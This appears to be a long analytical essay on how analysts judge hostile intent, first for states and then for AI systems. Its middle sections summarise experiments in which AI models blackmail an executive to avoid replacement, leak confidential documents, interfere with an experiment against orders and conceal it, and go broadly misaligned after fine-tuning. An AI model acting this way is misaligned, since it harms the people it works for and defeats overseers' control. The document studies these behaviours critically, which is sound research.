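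Hostile intent in this sense is mainly a short-term forecast. A soldier who sees a car accelerating towards a checkpoint has to judge whether an attack is about to happen, but does not need to know whether the driver hates Americans or is acting because someone has threatened his family. The rules that the Department of Defense (2023) released give commanders a right and an obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent", so the evidence of intent has to be observable. The contents page also lists an appendix on indicators of hostile intent in space operations, where a commander will often be observing the movement of a machine.

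The definition keeps some idea of purpose because it refers to a use of force. A lorry with failed brakes could kill as many soldiers as a car bomb, but it would be odd to call that a use of force. A soldier may be unable to tell the two apart, and has to judge by speed, direction and the driver's response to warnings.

The rules also allow American units to attack members of a force that the proper authorities have declared hostile, without waiting for a hostile act or any demonstration of intent. According to the handbook chapter, the basis for engagement then shifts from conduct to status.

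### The evidence analysts use

Intelligence analysts have more time and more kinds of evidence than a soldier at a checkpoint. Lin, in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* (2012), lists intercepted communications, secret and published documents, aerial photographs, reports from agents, interviews with people who know an adversary's doctrine, and speeches and writings by the adversary's leaders. Even so, Lin finds that judgements about intent are generally more tentative than judgements about capability. Military intelligence officers told Gary Schaub, a researcher whom Lin cites, that this sort of analysis was more an art than a science.

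Military posture is the easiest evidence to collect, since tanks and airfields are hard to hide. When a state doubles its army or moves bridging equipment up to a river, analysts can ask why. But a state can use the same tanks to defend its border or to invade a neighbor. Written doctrine narrows the possibilities a little. Chinese military publications, for instance, say that a declaration of independence by Taiwan would bring conflict. Because that statement is conditional, it is especially useful for forecasting.

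Costly actions are supposed to reveal more about a state's intent than words do. Scholars call an action costly if it uses up significant resources that the state cannot recover, or severely limits what the state can do later. Joining a binding international organisation may qualify, as may invading a country or withdrawing from a country. The reasoning is that a free gesture does not help to tell peaceful states from aggressive ones, because both can make it.

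Suppose analysts think it equally likely that a rival is aggressive or peaceful, and its leader gives a speech about friendship. If aggressive leaders give such speeches as often as peaceful ones, the chance that this one is aggressive stays at 50 percent. Now suppose the rival withdraws its army from a neighbouring country. If 60 percent of peaceful states in its position would do that, but only 10 percent of aggressive ones, the chance of aggression falls to 10 divided by 70, or about 14 percent. The weakness of this method is that nobody knows the true percentages, so analysts who assume different figures will draw different conclusions from the same withdrawal.

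But speeches may deserve more weight than this reasoning gives them. *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order* (Bick and Potter, 2026) argues that American analysts have too often dismissed leaders' public statements as posturing. In the summer of 2021, Putin published a long essay on the historical unity of Russians and Ukrainians. It raised alarm but did not convince analysts or policymakers that an invasion was imminent. The intelligence agencies reached that conclusion only when they had specific intelligence on Moscow's plans.

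Bick and Potter admit that Putin also lied about what he would do next. He assured Barack Obama that Russia would not seize Crimea and, days before the 2022 invasion, told the German chancellor Olaf Scholz that he would pull troops back. Bick and Potter suggest that leaders' statements are a better guide to long-term aims than to timing or methods. This is plausible for Putin, but most of their examples are leaders who did what they had talked about. Leaders who made threats for years without acting on them would be a harder test of the advice.

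An intercepted plan is the most direct evidence of intent in the sense of a plan, and one settled the question in 2021. Such evidence is rare. It can also go out of date, as American officers knew from von Kluck's changes of mind. And a plan may reflect routine preparation rather than an intent to act, because general staffs write plans for every contingency.

### What leaders and intelligence officers relied on

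Yarhi-Milo examined which of these kinds of evidence governments use. Her three cases are British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American assessments of the Soviet Union during the Carter administration and during Reagan's second term. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She did not try to establish whether the assessments were correct, because that would have required knowing what Hitler or the Soviet leaders believed their own intentions to be.

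Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how observers judge an adversary's intentions. Under the capabilities thesis, they infer intentions from the adversary's military power, especially changes in it. Under the behaviour thesis, they rely on other actions that require sacrifice, such as interventions abroad and treaties. Under her own selective attention thesis, what observers notice depends on who they are. Political leaders rely on their existing beliefs and vivid personal impressions, while intelligence organisations focus on what they are most expert at measuring, which is usually weapons.

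Carter's advisers hardly cited the Soviet military build-up of the late 1970s as evidence of Soviet intentions, though they should have if the capabilities thesis were right about leaders. Brzezinski told Carter in 1977 that he did not know why the Soviets were building so much. He relied instead on Soviet behaviour, and in February 1978 he gave the president a table that sorted that behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant.

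Carter said that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else during his time in office. The invasion was costly, but Yarhi-Milo thinks part of its effect on Carter was personal. He had met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in Vienna six months earlier, believed they had reached an understanding, and took Brezhnev's excuse for the invasion as an insult to his intelligence. Vance called the same invasion an aberration.

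Personal impressions pushed Reagan the other way. In 1983 he had called the Soviet Union an evil empire. Over four summits he came to like and trust its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and by mid-1988 he believed Soviet intentions had changed. Gorbachev had also made concessions that were major by anyone's standard, such as accepting unequal cuts in medium-range missiles and starting to withdraw from Afghanistan. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until 1987, saw no evidence of changed intentions in either.

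Intelligence agencies used different evidence. Under Carter, they all judged Soviet intentions from Soviet military strength, although the CIA and the State Department's analysts thought the Soviet Union opportunistic and the military agencies thought it expansionist. Under Reagan, the agencies treated Gorbachev's proposals in their joint estimates as tactics to gain time for rebuilding Soviet power. They did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan had. George Tenet, a later CIA director whom Yarhi-Milo quotes, thought that agencies could count people far more reliably than they could tell what those people were thinking.

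The British case follows the same pattern. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote to his sister that Hitler could be relied upon once he had given his word. The Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, were meanwhile counting German divisions. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be prepared for war before January 1942, but it invaded Poland in September 1939.

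There is good evidence that leaders and intelligence organisations attended to different things, but weaker evidence about why. This is particularly true of the British case, where the Foreign Office was responsible for assessing political intentions and the Chiefs of Staff had less reason to look beyond weapons. All three cases also concern Western democracies assessing dictatorships, because the archives of non-democratic governments are not open enough for a comparable study.

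Leaders would not always do better to set aside their instincts and listen to the experts. Chamberlain's impressions misled him about Hitler, but Reagan's alerted him to a change in Soviet policy before his intelligence agencies accepted it. Those who were right did not necessarily reason better. Jervis observed in 1968 that Winston Churchill, who was right about the Nazis, had not approached each of their actions with an open mind either.

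Yarhi-Milo found that intelligence analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project Soviet capabilities, then used those projections to infer intentions. This is awkward for the threat formula, which multiplies intent by capability. If an analyst sets intent equal to capability, the formula becomes capability squared. A rival whose capability doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 then appears four times as threatening, with the score rising from 0.16 to 0.64, although the analyst has learned only that its capability doubled.

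### Should planners ignore intent?

Intentions are hard to read and can change faster than armies can, so some strategists would rather plan against capabilities alone, as the American army's doctrine of enemy capabilities did for the battlefield. A government that sincerely wants peace may still be unable to bind its successors. Jervis wrote in 1978 that "minds can be changed, new leaders can come to power, values can shift". A country that disarmed because its neighbour was friendly might need ten years to rearm if that neighbour then elected a hostile government. John Mearsheimer, a theorist of great-power politics whom Yarhi-Milo cites, goes further and holds that states must assume the worst about one another's intentions.

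Assuming the worst about every state means setting intent at 1 in the formula, so that threat equals capability and every strong neighbour counts as a threat. France would then score 0.9 against Britain, higher than the 0.81 for an equally capable, openly hostile state whose intent an analyst has estimated at 0.9. A government that ranked dangers this way would spend its money watching its allies. It would also have no use for diplomacy, because better relations could never lower the score.

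Worst-case planning is expensive even when the rival really is hostile. Lin quotes Lyndon Johnson, who said in 1967 that satellite photographs had shown American guesses about enemy missile numbers to be badly wrong. Johnson said the United States had been building weapons it did not need and "harboring fears that we didn't need to have". The mistaken guesses were about capability, which is supposed to be easier to estimate reliably than intent.

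Capability is even harder to observe when the weapon is software. The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, even though a fault in its random number generator slowed its spread considerably. Nobody could have known about the fault, or how much worse a corrected version would be, without reading the code. Software also costs nothing to copy, and its makers can improve it quickly. The argument for planning against capabilities assumes that they are visible and change slowly, so it is weaker for cyberweapons than for conventional armies in Europe. Lin expects analysts who lack information about cyberweapons to assume the worst about capability as well.

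In Yarhi-Milo's cases, none of the three groups of leaders treated military power as the main evidence of long-term intentions, so Mearsheimer's rule describes their behavior poorly. The rule might still be good advice, and people who think so can cite Chamberlain's case.

How long a government can safely wait for evidence of intent depends largely on how badly a mistake would hurt it. Jervis illustrates this with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with a stable government, and could let an aggressor reveal its intentions before responding. Austria had strong powers on its borders and feared that revolutions abroad would spread. By the time an aggressor had revealed its intentions, Austria would already be in serious danger, so it tried to control its neighbours' affairs in advance, and they bore the effects of its caution. The same reasoning would favour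 planning against capability where a first attack could be ruinous, and gathering evidence about intent where there is time to recover.

### How a suspicion can come true

Those effects are examples of the security dilemma, as was the arms race that Singer wanted to reverse. Jervis contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars. A state that builds warships to protect its trade can also use them to raid other countries' coasts.

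Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. When Germany began building a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that the two fleets were not comparable. If the German fleet became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Grey sensibly inferred a danger from a capability. But the British tended to overlook that their own navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade in any quarrel, whether or not they intended it for that purpose.

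Suppose two states both want only to be left alone. One builds a fleet for protection. The other sees the fleet, infers hostile intent and builds a larger one. The first state knows it had no hostile plans, so it takes this reaction as a sign of aggression rather than fear, and it draws up plans to destroy the other fleet in harbour. An analyst in the second state who steals those plans will feel vindicated, because they show hostile intent. But that intent did not exist when the analyst first inferred it, and the inference helped to produce it.

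The story is persuasive, but it assumes that both sides began with peaceful aims, and real rivals sometimes don't. Jervis judged the British half right, because the German navy was in fact meant for use against Britain. In 1968 he had made a similar complaint about scholars who explained the Cold War as a spiral of mutual misperception. To a lesser extent, he included J. David Singer, who wrote the threat formula. Jervis wrote that these scholars assumed the Soviet Union was a status quo power acting out of fear, and gave little or no evidence for it. Their opponents, who favoured deterrence, assumed that it was aggressive. Jervis thought the two camps differed more in their estimates of Soviet intentions than in their values or their theories of international politics.

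Governments therefore can't avoid estimating intent by looking only at capabilities. Arming against a neighbour's capability will affect what the neighbour does, and whether it provokes or deters the neighbour depends on what the neighbour already wanted.

### Questions for an unfamiliar actor

When analysts assess a new kind of actor and have no past assessments to draw on, the question they need to answer depends on which sense of intent they use. If intent is a forecast, the question is what the actor will do in stated circumstances. A record of its behaviour may be enough to answer this if the new circumstances resemble the old ones, even if nobody understands how the actor works.

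If intent means a plan, the analyst has to ask whether the actor chooses its actions for the results it expects from them. Behaviour is evidence here too, but it may not be conclusive, since Brzezinski and Vance could look at the same Soviet interventions and disagree about whether they followed a plan. If intent means ill will, the analyst has to ask whether the actor wants to harm anyone. Analysts can assume that a foreign government is run by people who are capable of wanting this, but with an unfamiliar kind of actor they would first have to establish that capacity.

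## Do trained AI systems develop goals that nobody gave them?

An analyst assessing an unfamiliar AI system can first ask whether it pursues goals that nobody gave it, which is a simpler question than whether it has intent. Researchers understand fairly well how training could produce such goals, and since 2025 they have run many experiments to test whether it does.

### How training produces the wrong goal

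Developers can seldom score exactly what they want, so they score something that usually accompanies it. For example, a company that wants a chatbot to give good advice may score each answer by whether the user approves. Suppose that in 1,000 practice conversations the user is wrong about something important, and the model corrects half of these users and agrees with the other half. If users approve of 40 percent of the corrections and 80 percent of the agreeable answers, training rewards 200 corrections and 400 agreeable answers. This makes the model more likely to agree in the next round, so training then rewards agreement even more often and corrections less often. Nobody chose flattery as a goal, but after enough rounds the model flatters reliably. When a model exploits a difference like this between the score and what the developers wanted, researchers call it reward hacking.

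A system can also learn the wrong goal when the scoring rule is right, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. The learned goal matches the intended one throughout training and departs from it only in conditions that the training left out. The researchers wanted the coin-running agent to reach the coin, and it scored by doing so, but it learned to go right instead. If the designers had moved the coin away from the far right in 1 level out of 100, an agent that always went right would still have scored about 99 percent, so training would have had only a little to correct.

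Developers can correct flattery with a better scoring rule and the coin-runner's behavior with more varied training levels. Both fixes are difficult for a system that does general office work, because nobody can list in advance every situation it will encounter.

Few researchers dispute that these failures happen. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises much of the research on misaligned AI but accepts that a large literature documents both. Researchers disagree about whether training also produces goals more worrying than flattery or running to the right.

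### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

One reason to expect more worrying goals is instrumental convergence, the argument that many different final goals give an AI reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and keeping its access and resources.

Suppose an AI agent has the job of translating an archive. The translation has a 95 percent chance of being finished if the agent keeps running, and a 60 percent chance of being finished by somebody else if its operators switch it off. An agent that picks whichever action makes a finished translation most likely will favour staying on, although nobody mentioned survival and the agent need not fear anything. The same reasoning applies to selling houses or looking for a malaria drug. Money, computing power and access to accounts also help with most jobs.

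The argument applies only if the agent chooses actions for their later results, but training may instead produce a system that mostly reacts to the latest message. Resistance must also serve the agent's final goal. If a replacement would finish the translation 99 percent of the time, an agent following the same reasoning would step aside. One formal version of the argument, which Summerfield and colleagues cite, averages over every theoretically possible reward function, but developers do not pick theirs at random.

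Intermediate goals are often harmless. A coding agent may download a software library because it needs one, without anybody telling it to. Intermediate goals become worrying when pursuing them harms the people the agent works for.

### Blackmail at a fictional firm

Anthropic's June 2025 study, *Agentic misalignment*, set up cases of this kind at a simulated firm, where models blackmailed an executive. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, and each could send emails without approval.

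The researchers varied whether the firm was about to replace the model and whether the firm's new direction conflicted with a goal in the model's instructions, usually to serve American interests. Besides the scenario with the executive's affair, they also used one in which a competitor asked the model for confidential documents. They did not instruct any model to blackmail anyone or leak anything. The table gives the results for six of the models, as a percentage of 100 runs.

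| Model | Blackmail: replacement and conflicting goal | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked a document, in a single run. So coming across a secret was not enough to make the models blackmail someone. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage, given along with other prohibitions, cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent.

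The replacement-only version best tests the convergence argument. In the emails, the new system had exactly the same goals and performed better, so a model pursuing only the firm's aims had no reason to resist. GPT-4.1 roughly fit the argument, blackmailing in 80 percent of runs when its successor had opposite goals and in none when its successor shared its goals. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate hardly changed. In their written reasoning, some models expressed doubt about the description of the new system, and others simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive, from poor reasoning or from suspicion of the set-up.

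Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, in four opposed pairs, each in conflict with the firm's direction. Claude leaked documents at least occasionally under all eight. Opposite goals led to the same act, as expected if the convergence argument is right, but the same act was available in the scenario each time. The leak rate also varied widely, from 84 percent when the goal was individual autonomy to 2 percent when it was to put ethical principles first.

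In the versions with a conflicting goal, people gave the model its final goal, and the model chose only the harmful means of pursuing it. The replacement-only version comes closest to showing a goal that nobody gave, because the instructions set no objective and many models still acted to stay in operation.

### What the critics say

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, which some people took as evidence that she could combine words creatively. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs.

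Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers also rely too much on striking anecdotes. One popular story is that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, deceived a worker it had hired online. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested hiring the worker and did the web browsing for the model. Summerfield's group also complains that many studies lack proper control conditions. Neither objection weakens Anthropic's main results much, because they rest on 100 runs per version and include controls.

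Their objection to contrived scenarios is more serious. The blackmail scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under heavy pressure. Anthropic concedes this and adds that its researchers kept rewriting the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They also placed the important facts close together, which may have hinted to the model that it should use them. A rate of 96 percent in such a scenario therefore does not show how often the model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should prepare for such behaviour, but it also accepts that tests designed to provoke it do not establish what deployed models will do.

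Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a sinister cover story can make ordinary confusion look like scheming. Nobody would be alarmed if a model told to recommend one dessert learned that another was better and wavered between them. They argue that many of the experiments have the same structure. Confusion may explain some of the results with conflicting goals, but it explains the replacement-only results less well, because in those runs the instructions gave the model no goal to waver over.

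Their last objection is to language that credits models with beliefs and desires, such as Anthropic's phrase "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. The performance does not reveal what the actor wants or how he behaves off stage. This is a fair warning against inferring a model's character from one scenario, but unlike an actor on stage, an AI agent playing the same part with a real email account could harm someone, because it would send a real threat.

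### A script from science fiction

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later gave an explanation close to the actor comparison. They attribute the blackmail largely to gaps in safety training, which for the Claude 4 models consisted mostly of ordinary chat and had no examples of a model using tools such as email. They suggest that the model, in an unfamiliar situation, fell back on the text it had first learned from, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as AIs in science fiction often do.

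There is some evidence that a model's misbehavior depends on the character it takes on. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the new name led it to play a different character. The researchers also trained a model on invented stories about AIs that behaved well, none of them specifically about blackmail, and it misbehaved less. A large set of such stories, combined with documents describing the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

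Another approach was to train on scenarios much like the tests. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also had the AI explain its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked at least as well.

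According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios like those in the tests. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test can hide a problem without removing much of it. Sonnet 4.5's near-zero score is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in other situations than the same score would be for a model without that training.

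If stories about other AIs can change the rate this much, the original behaviour looks more like a role the scenario prompted than a fixed drive to survive. Even so, no developer had asked for a model that acts like a fictional villain when its job is at risk.

### Newer models, newer scenarios

Some of the same researchers later looked for other failures in newer models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which the model works as a research agent at an AI company that is about to run an experiment. According to the records the model reads, it has already objected and its managers have overruled it. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models.

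Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment without permission in 19 of its 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once, and the other ten models never concealed any. Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, interfered in 13 runs but told the team each time.

With only 20 runs, a model that never interfered covertly could still have a true rate of up to about 16 percent, by the statistical method the study uses for its error bars. Lynch and colleagues also searched deliberately for failures and developed this scenario largely on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so they caution against using the results to rank models. Gemini acted on a grievance that the scenario had placed in the records. This shows that a model will sometimes act on such a grievance against orders, but not that it would have formed one by itself.

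In 2025 Anthropic knew of no case of this behaviour in real use. Lynch and colleagues cite a similar incident, in which a volunteer who maintains a software library rejected an autonomous agent's code and the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed. One incident doesn't show how common such behaviour is, but no researcher had designed this situation to produce it.

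### Harm without a goal

Training can also make a model behave badly without giving it a goal. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 coding tasks. Every example answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about.

The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but its behavior also changed outside coding. It said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions. On a selected set of questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

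In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters more than the code itself. A model that learns to insert flaws into a user's program without telling them may be learning to act like the kind of person who would do that, who might also give bad advice on other subjects.

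Other researchers have found the same effect with different models and different bad examples. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial material raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. The effect varies with the question. Betley and colleagues saw more misaligned answers when the questions resembled the training examples in format. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found differences between questions, and found that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict its scores on particular questions afterwards.

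Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "non-goal-directed". Praising Nazis and recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine serve no common purpose. The result is poor evidence that training creates goals, though it shows that developers can change a model's behaviour far more widely than they meant to.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

If a system ranks outcomes consistently, that is some evidence that it has goals, and researchers can test for this by asking a model to choose between pairs of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to make such choices from a set of 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a coffee mug to stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They asked each question 20 times, half of them with the options in reverse order.

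They then checked whether a single scale of value could account for the answers. In their method, each outcome has an average value, μ, and a spread, σ, which allows for inconsistency. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x has an average value of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time.

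A scale fitted to some of GPT-4o's choices predicted 92 percent of the others, compared with about 50 percent for a program that answered at random. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest produced circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in fewer than 1 percent of the cases tested. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have already emerged in AI models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found few circular preferences when models chose between investments, but the models often broke the rule that a new option should not change how a chooser ranks the existing ones.

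*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) examines the inconsistencies more closely. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time. If it has one ranking plus random noise, it should choose A over C at least 70 percent of the time. Seven models broke this rule more often than chance could explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same. In a set of moral dilemmas, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

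A mixture of several internally consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the writing of millions of people may carry many of their points of view. That is plausible for moral dilemmas, but nearly five rankings were also needed to explain one model's answers about which American cities have more people. Those questions have factual answers, so at least some of the inconsistency must come from something other than competing values.

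Even a consistent preference may have no effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models and found them highly consistent. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant proposals, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The outcomes varied in how highly the model had ranked them.

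If the preferences motivated the models, the models should have written better when promised outcomes they ranked highly. Judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred that work 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time, so the models were able to improve and the judges were able to detect it. The experiment tested only writing quality, though, and a preference that does not improve an essay might still affect a choice between two actions.

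Some evidence suggests that models' choices also shift between settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated preferences with their choices in three games that set a player's own gain against wider interests. The models chose their own gain more often than an analyst would have predicted from their stated concern for others and the environment.

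### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

Other researchers measure how well a model pursues a goal they set, rather than what it prefers. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way across a grid to a target square. It did worse on larger and more maze-like grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests it was responding to the task and not to a familiar layout.

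In one version, the model had to fetch a key to get past a locked door. It succeeded every time, so it could pursue an intermediate goal when it needed one. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. This could be a very small unintended goal, or only a habit of associating keys with progress.

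The researchers also examined the network's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the target. The model's moves broadly fitted this map, so they had some connection to its internal representation of the target, at least in a small grid where people had chosen the goal.

Longer tasks give a model more chances to lose track. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

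error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. A model that consistently pursued a wrong goal would have high bias and low variance. If squared bias is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, variance accounts for three-quarters of the error.

On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, the share of error due to inconsistency rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but tended to be as inconsistent or more so on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

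That forecast goes some way beyond the experiments, which used models from 2025 and mostly tasks with known right answers. The researchers point out that bias can come from a scoring rule that does not match what people wanted, as with the flattering chatbot, or from a model that departs from its scoring rule. They believe their tasks contained little of the first problem but worry that it could dominate in more capable systems. Their results are therefore weak evidence about models that learn from badly chosen scoring rules.

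In Anthropic's tests, models behaved as if they had a goal within a scenario, taking steps that nobody had requested in order to stay in operation or serve an end their employer had abandoned. But this behaviour depended heavily on the details of the scenario, including the model's instructions and even its name. None of these experiments shows a model carrying a goal of its own from one setting to another.

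## Do such goals count as intent?

Whether behaviour like that in Anthropic's tests counts as intent depends on what the word means. If intent means a forecast of what a system will do, AI systems easily have it. If it means a plan, some now have something very like it within a single task. If it means ill will towards people, nobody has good evidence that any of them has it.

### What a forecast requires

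If intent means a forecast of behavior, a system has it when it behaves regularly enough for someone to predict what it will do in given circumstances. The blackmail rates Anthropic reported are forecasts of this kind, though they cover one contrived scenario.

Refusing to rule something out is also a loose forecast. Constantin (2026), in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, reports that OpenAI told British MPs "I cannot assure the committee" about rogue AI, and that more incidents might come. The company was in effect saying that the chance was above zero, which it could do without any theory of what its models want.

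The obvious objection is that this sense of intent is too broad. Engineers can forecast that a river will flood after a week of rain, or that an old electrical transformer will fail on a hot afternoon. If intent is only a forecast of what something will do, the river has intent too, and there is no longer a difference between a threat and a hazard.

Jervis avoided this problem because he was writing about states, which everyone already counts as actors. An analyst can also limit the question to actors, but then needs some other reason to call an AI system one. So the objection is right about the word "intent", but it matters less to the score. An analyst who expects a system to destroy records in 5 percent of certain situations can multiply that probability by capability, whether or not it is called intent. Flood engineers do similar arithmetic with the chance of a flood, without assuming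 that rivers have intent.

### Reasons, plans and chess computers

Intent as plan requires more, because the system has to select its actions in order to bring about an outcome. Philosophers have spent decades on what "in order to" means, and *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) traces the modern debate to the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe argued that people act intentionally when the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for their reason, applies to what they do. In her example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. His arm also casts a shadow on some rocks. If he hasn't noticed the shadow, he has no reason for casting it, so he doesn't cast it intentionally.

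A language model will give a fluent answer to "Why?" about almost anything it has done, so the answer alone is weak evidence of intent. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher whom Fourie also discusses, added that the reason must cause the action, where a reason is something the agent wants paired with a belief about how to get it. Applying this condition to an AI system means checking whether the supposed reason affects what the system does.

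Michael Bratman, another American philosopher, thought this left out commitment. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he described intentions as parts of plans that people settle on and mostly stick to. Someone who intends to catch the early train works out how to get to the station, turns down an invitation to breakfast, and doesn't reconsider unless something changes.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett took a more permissive view than any of them. A person playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move by tracing the circuits, but it is far quicker to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will pick a good move. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance, and held that a system has beliefs and desires if the method reliably predicts its behaviour. Assuming that a river wants to reach the sea adds nothing to what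 we can already predict from gravity. Dennett's view therefore offers a way to tell actors from hazards, which the forecast sense lacks.

How much an AI must do to count as having intent depends on which account of intent an analyst adopts. An ordinary chess program meets Dennett's standard, but it has a weaker claim under Bratman's if it works out each move afresh and keeps no commitments from one turn to the next.

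### Definitions that can be calculated

Computer scientists have tried to define intent precisely enough to apply it to machines. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently if its action had not affected that outcome.

Their definition needs a list of the actions open to the agent, its beliefs about what each would cause, and a utility, which is a number for how much it values each possible result. An agent acts intentionally if it has at least one alternative and none looks better to it. An epileptic seizure is not intentional because the person has no alternative.

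For outcomes, the condition in simplified notation is

E(a) ≤ E(a′ with O fixed).

Here a is the action the agent took and a′ is some alternative. E is expected utility, the average utility of everything the agent thinks might happen, weighted by probability. "O fixed" means that the outcomes in the set O turn out as they would have under a, even though the agent does a′. In other words, if the agent would get those outcomes either way, it would have no further reason to prefer a.

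The full definition also allows O to be part of a larger set of outcomes, provided the set contains nothing unnecessary. This covers a bomber who wants two people dead and would plant the bomb for either one alone. The ban on unnecessary members excludes a bystander whose death gives the bomber nothing. Under a further condition, the agent intends only the best result it thinks possible. A surgeon whose patient dies during surgery intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

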